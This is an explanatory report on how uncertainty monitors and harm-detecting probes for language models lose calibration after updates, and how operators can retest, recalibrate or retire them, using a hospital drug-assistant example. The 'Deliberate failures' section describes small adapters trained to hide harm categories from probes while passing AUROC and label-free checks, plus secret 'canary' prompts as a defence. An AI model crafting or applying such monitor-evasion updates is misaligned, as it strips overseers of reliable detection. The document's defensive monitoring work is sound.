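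The operator needs graded answers to choose T, a or b. Shire and Kim report that the anonymous study of vision-language models proved that no map computed from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated for every update.

Conformal methods use the rank of a score among reference cases, so they don't assume any particular curve. Suppose the hospital has n graded right answers from the new model and wants a false-positive rate of at most α. It sorts their scores from lowest to highest, takes the one in position

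k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

and flags any new answer that scores higher. With 1,000 right answers and an α of 1%, k is 991, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score, almost exactly where Shire and Kim's reset would put it. With fewer than 99 right answers, k is larger than n, and the method can't promise a 1% rate at all.

The guarantee requires the reference answers and the next right answer to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Scores from before an update generally fail this condition because a different model produced them. Shire and Kim point out that scores computed after the update could satisfy it if the reference cases come from the population the monitor serves.

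Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over possible reference sets. An unlucky set of 1,000 answers could give a true rate well above 1%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 1%, the hospital would have to use the fifth-highest score as the threshold, which lowers the expected rate to about 0.5% and reduces detection somewhat. The guarantee also applies only to right answers as a whole. If 5% of them concern children's doses, the monitor could flag 10% of those and 0.5% of the rest and still meet its 1% target.

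### Does the Calibrated Entropy Score remove the need for a threshold update?

Villani and colleagues propose a score that they describe as comparable across models and tasks without recalibrating the threshold. Their Calibrated Entropy Score, or CES, compares an answer's token entropies with a reference distribution. Let F(x) be the share of tokens in known right answers whose entropy is at most x. Then

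CES = √(F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy)).

The earlier sotorasib answer had a mean entropy of 0.12 and a maximum of 0.67. If 80% of the reference tokens have an entropy of at most 0.12 and 98% have at most 0.67, the answer's CES is √(0.80 × 0.98) ≈ 0.89.

This protects against one kind of update. If fine-tuning halves every token's entropy and the operator rebuilds F from the new model's answers, each answer keeps its old score. With the old F, the scores would fall. The operator therefore has to update a reference distribution instead of a threshold. In the experiments, Villani and colleagues built a separate F for each of the 80 combinations of model and question set.

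Even with a rebuilt F, one threshold won't work for every model, because the score depends on the shape of the entropy distribution. Suppose the token entropies in one model's correct answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and F(0.5) is 0.5, so a typical long correct answer scores about √0.5 = 0.71. In a second model, 90% of tokens have zero entropy and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 2. The mean is 0.1 and F(0.1) is 0.905, so a typical long correct answer scores about √0.905 = 0.95. A threshold of 0.8 would flag almost none of the first model's long correct answers and almost all of the second's.

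The paper's own guarantee is too loose to settle the matter. It limits the false-positive rate to

exp(−2m(μ − μ₀)² / (ln d)²),

where m is the number of tokens in the answer, d is the size of the vocabulary, μ₀ is the mean entropy in right answers, and μ is a higher value that sets the threshold. For an answer of 50 tokens, a vocabulary of 128,000 and a μ that is 0.5 above μ₀, the formula promises only that the rate is below 83%. Promising 1% would take an answer of about 1,270 tokens. (The limit is much tighter, at about 6%, if the score uses only the 20 likeliest candidates at each step, as it did for OpenAI's models.) The proof also treats token entropies as independent, which is only roughly true. For practical use, Villani and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold from test samples set aside for the purpose.

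CES may still be useful as a low-effort repair, because rebuilding F requires almost no labels. A version that included every answer in F had the same median AUROC (0.653) as the version that used only right ones. This makes sense because right and wrong answers have similar token entropies. The largest gap between their cumulative distributions was typically 0.10, so at the median error rate of 27%, including the wrong answers would move F by only about 0.03.

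But the same overlap makes the signal weak. Ordinary mean entropy had a median AUROC of 0.652, so CES barely improved the ranking. Both figures also come from testing on the same answers used to build F. An unlabelled F can't show whether a fall in entropy was justified, so rebuilding it could make the scores look normal again while the monitor detects nothing.

### Mapping activations back to the old model

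If a probe's ranking has worsened, an operator can try *realignment*. The operator records the old and new models' activations on the same unlabelled prompts, then fits a matrix A that maps each new activation, h(new), close to the corresponding old one. The frozen probe then takes A × h(new) as input instead of h(new). Most customers of a hosted model can't do this because it requires activations from both versions.

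Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and training sample. Realignment met the success criterion in all 111 cases where the probe's ranking had deteriorated enough to need repair. That criterion was lenient, because a repair counted as a success if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or if the repaired probe's AUROC was above 0.70. A probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 would meet the second condition without any repair.

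The measured gains are more convincing than the perfect success rate. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC after the update, and realignment brought them back to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Probes for harmful requests returned to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951 originally. As controls, Duan fitted maps to mismatched pairs of activations and tried random rotations, and both made the probes much worse.

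Good ranking, as measured by AUROC, didn't guarantee the target false-positive rate. Shire and Kim fitted two kinds of map to the updates in both of their phases and to their own adapters. A ridge map is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, and a Procrustes map allows only rotations and reflections. AUROC held up with both maps, but it had barely fallen before they were applied. The table shows how often the false-positive rate at the old threshold was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5.

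| Updates | Ridge map | Procrustes map |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Second phase | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Adapters | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

One possible reason for the ridge map's failures is that a regression's predictions vary less than the values it predicts. If the mapped scores had a correlation of 0.9 with the old ones, their standard deviation would be about 10% smaller, and a threshold meant to flag 1% of benign prompts would flag 0.5%. Rotations don't shrink activations. With either map, the operator should measure the false-positive rate afterwards and reset the threshold if necessary.

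A simpler repair adjusts only the average and spread of each activation feature, but how well it works depends heavily on the mix of prompts used to estimate them. When Shire and Kim used equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, as in the probe's training data, false positives were 1.0 to 1.7 times the target. When they used realistic traffic, in which 1% of prompts were harmful, false positives were 5 to 24 times the target, which in eight of nine tests was worse than no repair. The probe was trained on data whose average fell midway between harmful and benign prompts. Recentring on mostly benign traffic moves ordinary prompts to that midpoint, so the probe scores them as more suspicious.

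Realignment suits an uncertainty probe less well than a harm probe. It is designed to recover the old probe's readings on the old model, so it also recovers uncertainty about questions that the new model has learned to answer. It cannot be applied to an entropy monitor that uses only the model's outputs, because such a monitor has no activations to map.

### Refitting the probe

Refitting means discarding the old probe and training a new one on the updated model's activations. In Duan's study, this recovered a median of 98% of the AUROC that the damaged probes had lost. Refitting can work even after a model has been deliberately trained against a probe. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), newly fitted probes ranked harmful and dishonest text nearly as well as probes on the original models did.

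Refitting a probe gains little if it still ranks prompts as well as it did before the update. When Shire and Kim refitted their probes, AUROC typically changed by less than 0.01, even though the frozen thresholds were badly off. Those monitors needed a new threshold, which would have taken 1,000 stored benign prompts, compared with the 4,000 labelled prompts used to fit each probe. A refitted probe also needs a new threshold, set on cases outside its training data, because its scores are on a different scale.

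Refitting an uncertainty probe requires labels from the new model. For a semantic entropy probe, the operator can produce them without human graders by sampling ten new answers to each training question and computing their semantic entropy. That would take 20,000 answers for 2,000 questions. A probe that predicts correctness needs graded answers. Refitting may still not help, because retrained hallucination probes have had mixed results.

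Refitting a semantic entropy probe can't help if the new model's sampled answers rarely disagree. Nearly every training question would be labeled "low entropy", so the probe would learn to predict low uncertainty even for answers that are consistently wrong.

### Changing the signal

When ten samples always agree, no threshold, curve or refitted semantic entropy probe can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the operator needs a score that still varies. Token entropy is the easiest replacement if the interface returns token probabilities, though in Liu's tests it did only modestly better than chance on such questions.

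Villani and colleagues compared several signals on eight sets of questions, without selecting questions whose samples agreed. The table gives the average AUROC for six of their models. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct. FAVA is a separate model that detects hallucinations in text.

| Model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | P(True) | FAVA |
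|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows, because the Llama and GPT models had different automatic graders. On GPT-4.1, token entropy beat semantic entropy on seven of the eight sets. P(True) had the highest average on all four GPT models but scored close to chance on the two Llama models. An operator therefore can't pick a replacement based on how it did on another model, and has to compare the candidates on graded answers from the new model.

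A better signal may still be too weak to rely on. If scores follow normal distributions, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.65 catches only about 14% of wrong answers at a 5% false-positive rate. At 0.75, the best average in the table, it catches about 25%. Token entropy and P(True) also depend on the monitored model's probabilities, so the next update could shift these scores again.

An external check avoids that dependence. The hospital could compare the assistant's answer with a drug database, which would list KRAS G12C as sotorasib's target even if the assistant confidently said G12D. This can catch errors that the model repeats in every sample. Villani and colleagues note, though, that checking claims against outside evidence takes time and works only where the evidence covers the claim. A second model such as FAVA can judge any answer, and its weights don't change when the hospital updates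 its assistant. But FAVA's averages in the table are only 0.58 to 0.63, and its error rates can still change if the new assistant makes different mistakes or words them differently.

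## When should a monitor be recalibrated, retested or retired?

An operator should retest a monitor after almost any update to the model it watches. If a new threshold brings the monitor's error rates back within limits set in advance, the operator should recalibrate it. If no threshold can, the operator should retire it. This rule is our own proposal, not one from a regulator or AI company. It is based on ideas from medicine and on the experiments on language models, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

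### What to write down before deployment

The hospital should first state which failure the monitor is meant to detect and what happens after an alarm. For example, the monitor might flag doubtful answers about drugs and send them to a pharmacist. This monitor would not cover deception, which entropy scores can't detect, and nurses would have no reason to treat an unflagged answer as checked.

The hospital also needs a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-positive rate. Suppose it requires the monitor to catch at least 45% of wrong answers and flag at most 8% of right ones. Together, these two limits imply a limit on ranking. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves with equal spreads,

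lowest acceptable AUROC = Φ((z(0.92) + z(0.45))/√2) = Φ((1.405 − 0.126)/√2) = 0.82,

where z(p) is the point with a share p of the standard normal distribution below it. If the AUROC is lower than that, no threshold can meet both limits. Even these modest limits would rule out many monitors before any update. With the average AUROC of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy, catching 45% of wrong answers would mean flagging about 10% of right ones.

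Setting the limits is partly an ethical decision. Abbas and colleagues argue that operators shouldn't make it alone, because looser limits make more deployments look acceptable. They also want limits on severe failures to hold for each affected group as well as on average. For harms that nobody can sensibly price, they would cap the probability rather than let operators weigh the harm against savings.

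The stored test set should contain questions, reference answers, and the old model's answers and scores. But this set goes out of date as new drugs arrive, and the model could learn the answers if a vendor trains it on the hospital's logs. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend also testing each update on a second, fresh set.

Finally, the hospital needs a fallback that it can use. It could keep the previous version of the assistant, have pharmacists check every answer, or stop using the assistant for drug questions. If the assistant answers 1,000 drug questions a day and each check takes two minutes, checking them all takes about 33 hours a day, or more than four full-time pharmacists. A hospital that can't spare them should plan to switch the assistant off.

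### What to do after an update

The proposed procedure has five steps:

1. Run the stored questions through the updated model and compare the number of flags with the old number.
2. Grade fresh answers from the updated model, and measure the detection rate, the false-positive rate and AUROC.
3. If the monitor is outside its limits, apply the smallest repair that brings it back.
4. Test the repaired monitor on graded answers that played no part in the repair.
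5. If AUROC stays below its limit, retire the monitor.

Until the monitor passes, the hospital should keep using the old model or the fallback. Otherwise, nurses could discover during use that the monitor no longer works.

The first step takes little work and can reveal a gross failure within hours. But a stable flag count doesn't justify skipping the second step, because lower scores can hide a rise in errors.

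The hospital can reduce the grading in the second step. If the monitor flags 100 of 1,000 answers, pharmacists could grade all 100 flagged answers and a random 300 of the other 900, then count each wrong answer in the random sample as three. They would grade 400 answers instead of 1,000, but for a monitor that catches 50 of 90 wrong answers, the margin of error on the detection rate would widen from about 10 to about 15 percentage points.

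For an entropy monitor, the smallest repair is usually a new threshold. Duan tried repairs to probes in a different order, first realigning the activations, then recalibrating the scores, then training a small classifier on a few labels, and finally retraining the probe in full. Duan judged success by AUROC, which a new threshold can't change. An operator who has to keep error rates within limits should try a new threshold first, because that may be enough.

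If a new threshold isn't enough, the hospital can compare other scores on the updated model before giving up on uncertainty scores. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, the best score changed even within one training run. As Qwen 2.5 learned to translate, a score that compared the probabilities of its top answers did well in the first epochs, but a score that added those probabilities did better later.

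Sampling more answers or sampling at a higher temperature did little to help semantic entropy in Liu's tests on TruthfulQA, so neither looks like an easy way to avoid retiring a monitor that uses it. Going from three samples to ten cut the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group from 46% to 40%, and raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 cut it only to 38%. Token entropy isn't a safe replacement unless the operator checks it by topic. Liu found that it ranked answers usefully in 12 of TruthfulQA's 24 categories and the wrong way round in the other 12, though with about 33 questions per category, some of those reversals are probably due to chance.

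### An invented example with 1,000 questions

Suppose the hospital's assistant gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the monitor flags 100 answers, 60 of which are wrong. The hospital then installs an adapter trained on its own pharmacy handbook. Errors fall to 90, and the monitor flags only 40 answers. The adapter could have caused this drop in flags by lowering all the scores (case A) or by nearly erasing the difference in scores between right and wrong answers (case B). The hospital has to grade answers to find out which happened.

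| | Before | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Flagged at the old threshold | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong answers caught at the old threshold | 60 | 25 | 5 |
| Flagged at the new threshold | – | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong answers caught at the new threshold | – | 50 | 12 |
| Wrong answers missed in the end | 40 | 40 | 78 |
| Right answers flagged in the end | 40 | 50 | 88 |
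| AUROC implied by normal curves | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |

In case A, the pharmacist's records would look reassuring before the repair, because 25 of the 40 alarms would be correct (63%, compared with 60% before the update). But 65 wrong answers would reach the nurses instead of 40. Lowering the threshold until the monitor flags 100 answers brings the number of wrong answers reaching the nurses back to 40, with a detection rate of 56% and a false-positive rate of 5.5%.

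The hospital still has to confirm this on a second batch of answers. If another 1,000 questions gave the same figures, the 95% confidence intervals would be 45% to 65% for detection and 4.2% to 7.2% for false positives. Both intervals would be within the hospital's limits, though detection only barely. The hospital should recalibrate the monitor and keep it.

In case B, the new threshold also restores the pharmacist's usual workload, but the monitor catches only 12 of 90 wrong answers. Flagging 100 answers at random would catch nine on average, and 12 or more about one time in six. The AUROC of 0.55 is far below the limit of 0.82. Unless another repair or score works on the new model, the hospital should retire the monitor and use its fallback.

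Real results will often fall between these cases. If the new threshold caught 32 of the 90, the detection rate would be 36% and the implied AUROC 0.78, which isn't good enough for this hospital. The hospital should lower its limits only if the people who set them would have accepted the lower ones before seeing the result.

### How much testing each kind of update needs

The table gives the minimum to do after each kind of update. A full retest includes at least the first two steps, and the others if the monitor fails. The last column rates only the evidence for uncertainty-based monitors, which is often weaker than the evidence for probes that detect harmful prompts.

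| Update | Minimum action | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Full retest | 90 of 216 ranking measures changed significantly in *Confident in a Confidence Score* | Moderate: it tested uncertainty scores, but many of the original models weren't attempting the task |
| New adapter | Full retest for each adapter | Duan found large AUROC drops in 43% to 54% of cases; Haj Ahmed and colleagues saw entropy move in both directions | Moderate: the AUROC drops come from probes for harm and privacy |
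| Merging a tested adapter | Compare flags | Merging changed almost nothing in Duan's tests | Weak: one study, and only of probes |
| Quantisation | Compare flags and accuracy on stored questions; full retest if either moves | Duan found large drops in 1.9% of cases, but a very small model lost accuracy without losing confidence | Weak: few tests of uncertainty scores, mostly on small models |
| Preference training | Full retest, including a count of questions on which all samples agree | Average token entropy fell by 26% in one of Liu's models | Moderate for falling entropy, weak for lost ranking |
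| Reinforcement learning | Full retest | Confidence rose sharply in Ma and colleagues' model; AUROC fell on maths and rose on code | Weak: mostly one model |
| Distillation | Full retest, though an old probe may be worth keeping | AUROC changed by at most 0.011 on Tsatsos's main test | Weak: only harm probes |
| New release | Full retest | Shire and Kim found a release that cut false positives to a twentieth and another that doubled them | Weak for uncertainty scores, strong for harm probes |
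| New chat template or sampling settings | Compare flags and accuracy; full retest if either moves | Adding a template raised calibration error in a comparison of six models | Weak |
| Unexplained change in a hosted model | Treat as a new release | Providers seldom say what changed | A judgement, with no direct test |

The table includes retesting in doubtful cases because nobody has tracked frozen entropy monitors through a range of ordinary updates. If such a study found that most of them stayed valid, some rows could require less retesting.

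Quantisation gets a lighter check because it is meant to preserve the model's behaviour. Duan also recommends spot-checking quantised models rather than exempting them. With the cut-off for a large drop set anywhere from 0.03 to 0.07, fewer than 7% of Duan's quantised cases showed one, compared with more than 35% for every kind of adapter.

That lighter treatment shouldn't extend to every form of compression. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study of pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. After pruning removed two of every four weights, a frozen probe flagged fewer prompts at its old threshold. The study also found that a compressed model could stop refusing harmful requests while the probe's AUROC held up. An operator therefore has to retest the model's own safeguards separately from the monitor.

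### Retrain every time, or reuse until something fails?

Sahoo and colleagues want operators to retrain safety classifiers at every model update. Their evidence is a simulation that exaggerates how easily small changes break a classifier, and real updates have often left probes' rankings nearly intact. The policy also doesn't fit most uncertainty-based monitors, such as token entropy and semantic entropy, because they are formulas with nothing to retrain.

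Retraining a probe adds work without replacing the retest, because someone still has to set and check a new threshold. If the old probe would have passed the retest, the operator has gathered training labels unnecessarily. Sahoo and colleagues are more convincing when they say that operators need labelled test data at every update, which they describe as uncommon in practice. That supports retesting at every update, and retraining when the test shows a need.

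Duan's policy is closer to the one proposed here. It makes a retest the default after any fine-tuning and uses a statistical model to decide which probes to test first. However, the model predicts falls in AUROC, which barely changed when Shire and Kim's thresholds failed. Testing probes in order of expected AUROC loss could therefore put monitors with such failures last. Harm probes would be better ordered by Shire and Kim's estimate of the new false-positive rate. Entropy monitors could be ordered by the change in flags on the stored questions.

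Tsatsos makes the best case for reusing probes. Probes trained on a base model ranked harmful prompts about as well on its successors, so an auditor could avoid labelling data and training a new probe for each one. But a probe's threshold may not carry over. At their default threshold, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of benign but harmful-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

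Thresholds also failed to carry over between sets of prompts on an unchanged model. In Tsatsos's tests, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one set caught only 19% to 34% of those in another. Tsatsos therefore advises anyone deploying such a probe to recalibrate it and measure its false-positive rate on their own data.

A policy of reusing a monitor unless a check fails is therefore only as reliable as the check, and neither AUROC nor the number of flags is enough by itself. Still, reuse can be reasonable when mistakes do little harm. Abbas and colleagues contrast a research assistant, whose users can often check the source, with an offline clinical assistant, where the tolerance for severe errors is extremely low. The research assistant's operator could compare the number of flags after each update and grade answers only if it changed, but a hospital using the clinical assistant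 shouldn't wait for such a change before grading answers.

A team can also recalibrate at every release without first checking whether anything broke. Shire and Kim describe a security researcher, Berlin, who refits the relation between a detector's scores and its false-positive rate at each release, using the new scores of benign cases. To do the same, the hospital would first have to grade the new assistant's answers, which is most of the work of a retest.

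### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

The proposed rule borrows two practices from medicine, testing before repairing and preferring small repairs. But hospitals developed these practices for risk scores, which differ from language models in several important ways.

A heart surgery unit routinely records which patients die in hospital, but an assistant's operator has no such record of wrong answers, and the worst ones may be too rare to count. If one answer in 10,000 were dangerous, the operator would have to grade about 1.4 million answers to collect 140 dangerous ones. For rare failures, the operator therefore has to build test cases, for instance from harmful prompts or questions the assistant is known to get wrong. The monitor may detect these cases more easily than real ones, so a good result on them is only partly reassuring. Near misses and reported incidents can supply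 more realistic cases over time.

Whether an answer is correct is also more open to dispute than whether a patient died. Liu's automatic grader and TruthfulQA's reference answers had a kappa of 0.487, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Small grading errors can badly distort a retest, and in case A above they could lead the hospital to reject a monitor that works. Suppose the grader recognises every wrong answer but also marks 5% of the right ones as wrong. The measured detection rate would fall from 56% to 39%, because about 45 correct answers would be counted as errors and the monitor would have flagged hardly any of them.

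The hospital should use the same graders and instructions before and after an update, and have a second pharmacist grade a sample blind. If the monitor's pass or fail result depends on answers the graders dispute, the hospital should report the result under each grading and rely on its fallback until someone resolves the dispute.

Models may be updated faster than a monitor can be retested. EuroSCORE lasted 13 years, whereas each of the four base models that Tsatsos studied had at least two successors within months. If the hospital's pharmacists can grade 50 answers a day, a retest with 1,400 answers takes four weeks. If the vendor updated the assistant every fortnight, they could never finish testing one version before the next replaced it.

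A hospital that can choose when its model is updated should adopt updates only as fast as it can test them, even if that means skipping some. A hospital that can't should rely more on a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's confidence, such as a drug database.

**Many adapters on one model.** A vendor might serve 20 hospital departments from one base model, each with its own adapter. Retesting all 20 monitors on 1,400 answers each would mean grading 28,000 answers. Pooling answers across departments would require less grading but could hide a failing monitor. If 19 monitors caught 60% of wrong answers and one caught 10%, the average would still be 57.5%.

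A medical risk score such as EuroSCORE II can need a different correction in each hospital. Similarly, each department should have its own monitor thresholds and test results. Prioritizing which monitors to retest can reduce the work, because weak ones tend to fail repeatedly. Among the cases in which Duan's probes had a large AUROC drop under either LoRA or QLoRA, about three-quarters had one under both. A monitor that failed under the first few adapters should therefore be retested first on the next one.

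**Deliberate failures.** Unlike a change in EuroSCORE's patients, a model update can be designed to fool the monitor by whoever controls it. Shire and Kim hid single categories of harm from their probes with a very small adapter, trained to change the model's other behaviour as little as possible. The three updates that evaded both the AUROC check and the label-free check also scored within the range of harmless updates on a general-ability test of 2,376 school science questions, though only by one, two and four questions.

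Random monthly samples wouldn't reliably catch such an attack, because the targeted prompts might be rare. Shire and Kim propose keeping secret the separate labelled prompts that revealed the loss, which they call "canaries". After an update, the deployer uses them to measure how far detection has fallen in each category and raises an alarm if the largest fall is too big. At the stronger of two attack settings, the canaries flagged all eight updates that had substantially cut detection in the targeted category, even after the threshold was reset. The canaries gave only a rough measure of the loss, and they protect only the categories they cover.

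The hospital should therefore keep part of its stored test set secret and examine the results by topic. If an attacker trained the assistant to give the same false answer every time, no entropy threshold could detect the error, so the hospital would also need to check the most important answers against an outside source.

### What AI developers and AI rules require

Little has been published on how AI companies handle their monitors after an update. Shire and Kim cite work by Kramár and colleagues that informed the probes Google uses to detect misuse of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues tested probes at a single threshold, chosen on validation data. Shire and Kim stress that freezing such a threshold while the model changes is an assumption of their study, and they don't claim that any company does it.

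The EU and California both require developers of the most capable models to manage serious risks, and both let each developer set most of the details in its own framework. In the EU, developers can show compliance with the AI Act by voluntarily following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). Its safety chapter applies to companies that provide models posing "systemic" (very large-scale) risks, so it wouldn't govern the hospital's own assistant. The underlying duties took effect in August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

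Companies that sign the Code must assess risks fully before putting a model on the market. Afterwards they carry out lighter evaluations at "trigger points" that they choose and justify in their frameworks. These can depend on time, the computing power used in training, the stage of development or who has access. A company could therefore make every new release a trigger point and measure its monitors' false-positive and detection rates each time, but the Code's measures on frameworks don't require this.

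Signatories must also reassess the framework itself every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think it has become inadequate. One of the Code's examples of such grounds is a safety measure that has become, or is likely to become, "materially less effective". A probe that blocks requests for help with weapons could count as a safety measure, and losing half its detections would surely be material. But there are few signs when a monitor fails open, so a company that never retests the probe may never have grounds that require an early reassessment. The yearly review limits the delay, though a model can go through several releases in a year.

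California's law SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm ZwillGen says some of the law's duties apply to every developer of "frontier" models, the most advanced kind, while others apply only to those with annual revenues above $500 million. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report includes the model's intended uses and the kinds of output it can produce.

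The larger developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. Mayer Brown (2025) says it must describe how the developer assesses whether its safeguards are adequate when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the use of outside evaluators. DLA Piper (2025) adds that it must address the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use, which makes the condition of a company's monitors relevant. Developers must review the framework at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", which the law doesn't define, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

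These duties resemble the rules for medical devices more than the laboratory rule, because someone has to judge whether a model is "substantially modified" or a safeguard "materially less effective". Updates that look minor can move a threshold a long way, so a developer could comply more safely by writing a laboratory-style list into its own framework that requires retesting every monitor after each release, round of fine-tuning or change of chat template.

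The hospital can't count on benefiting from any of this. A developer's framework covers catastrophic risks from the developer's model, while the hospital's monitor flags wrong answers about drugs, using a threshold the developer may never have seen. The hospital's contract with the vendor could require fixed model versions, notice of every update, and continued access to the old model for at least the four weeks a retest takes.
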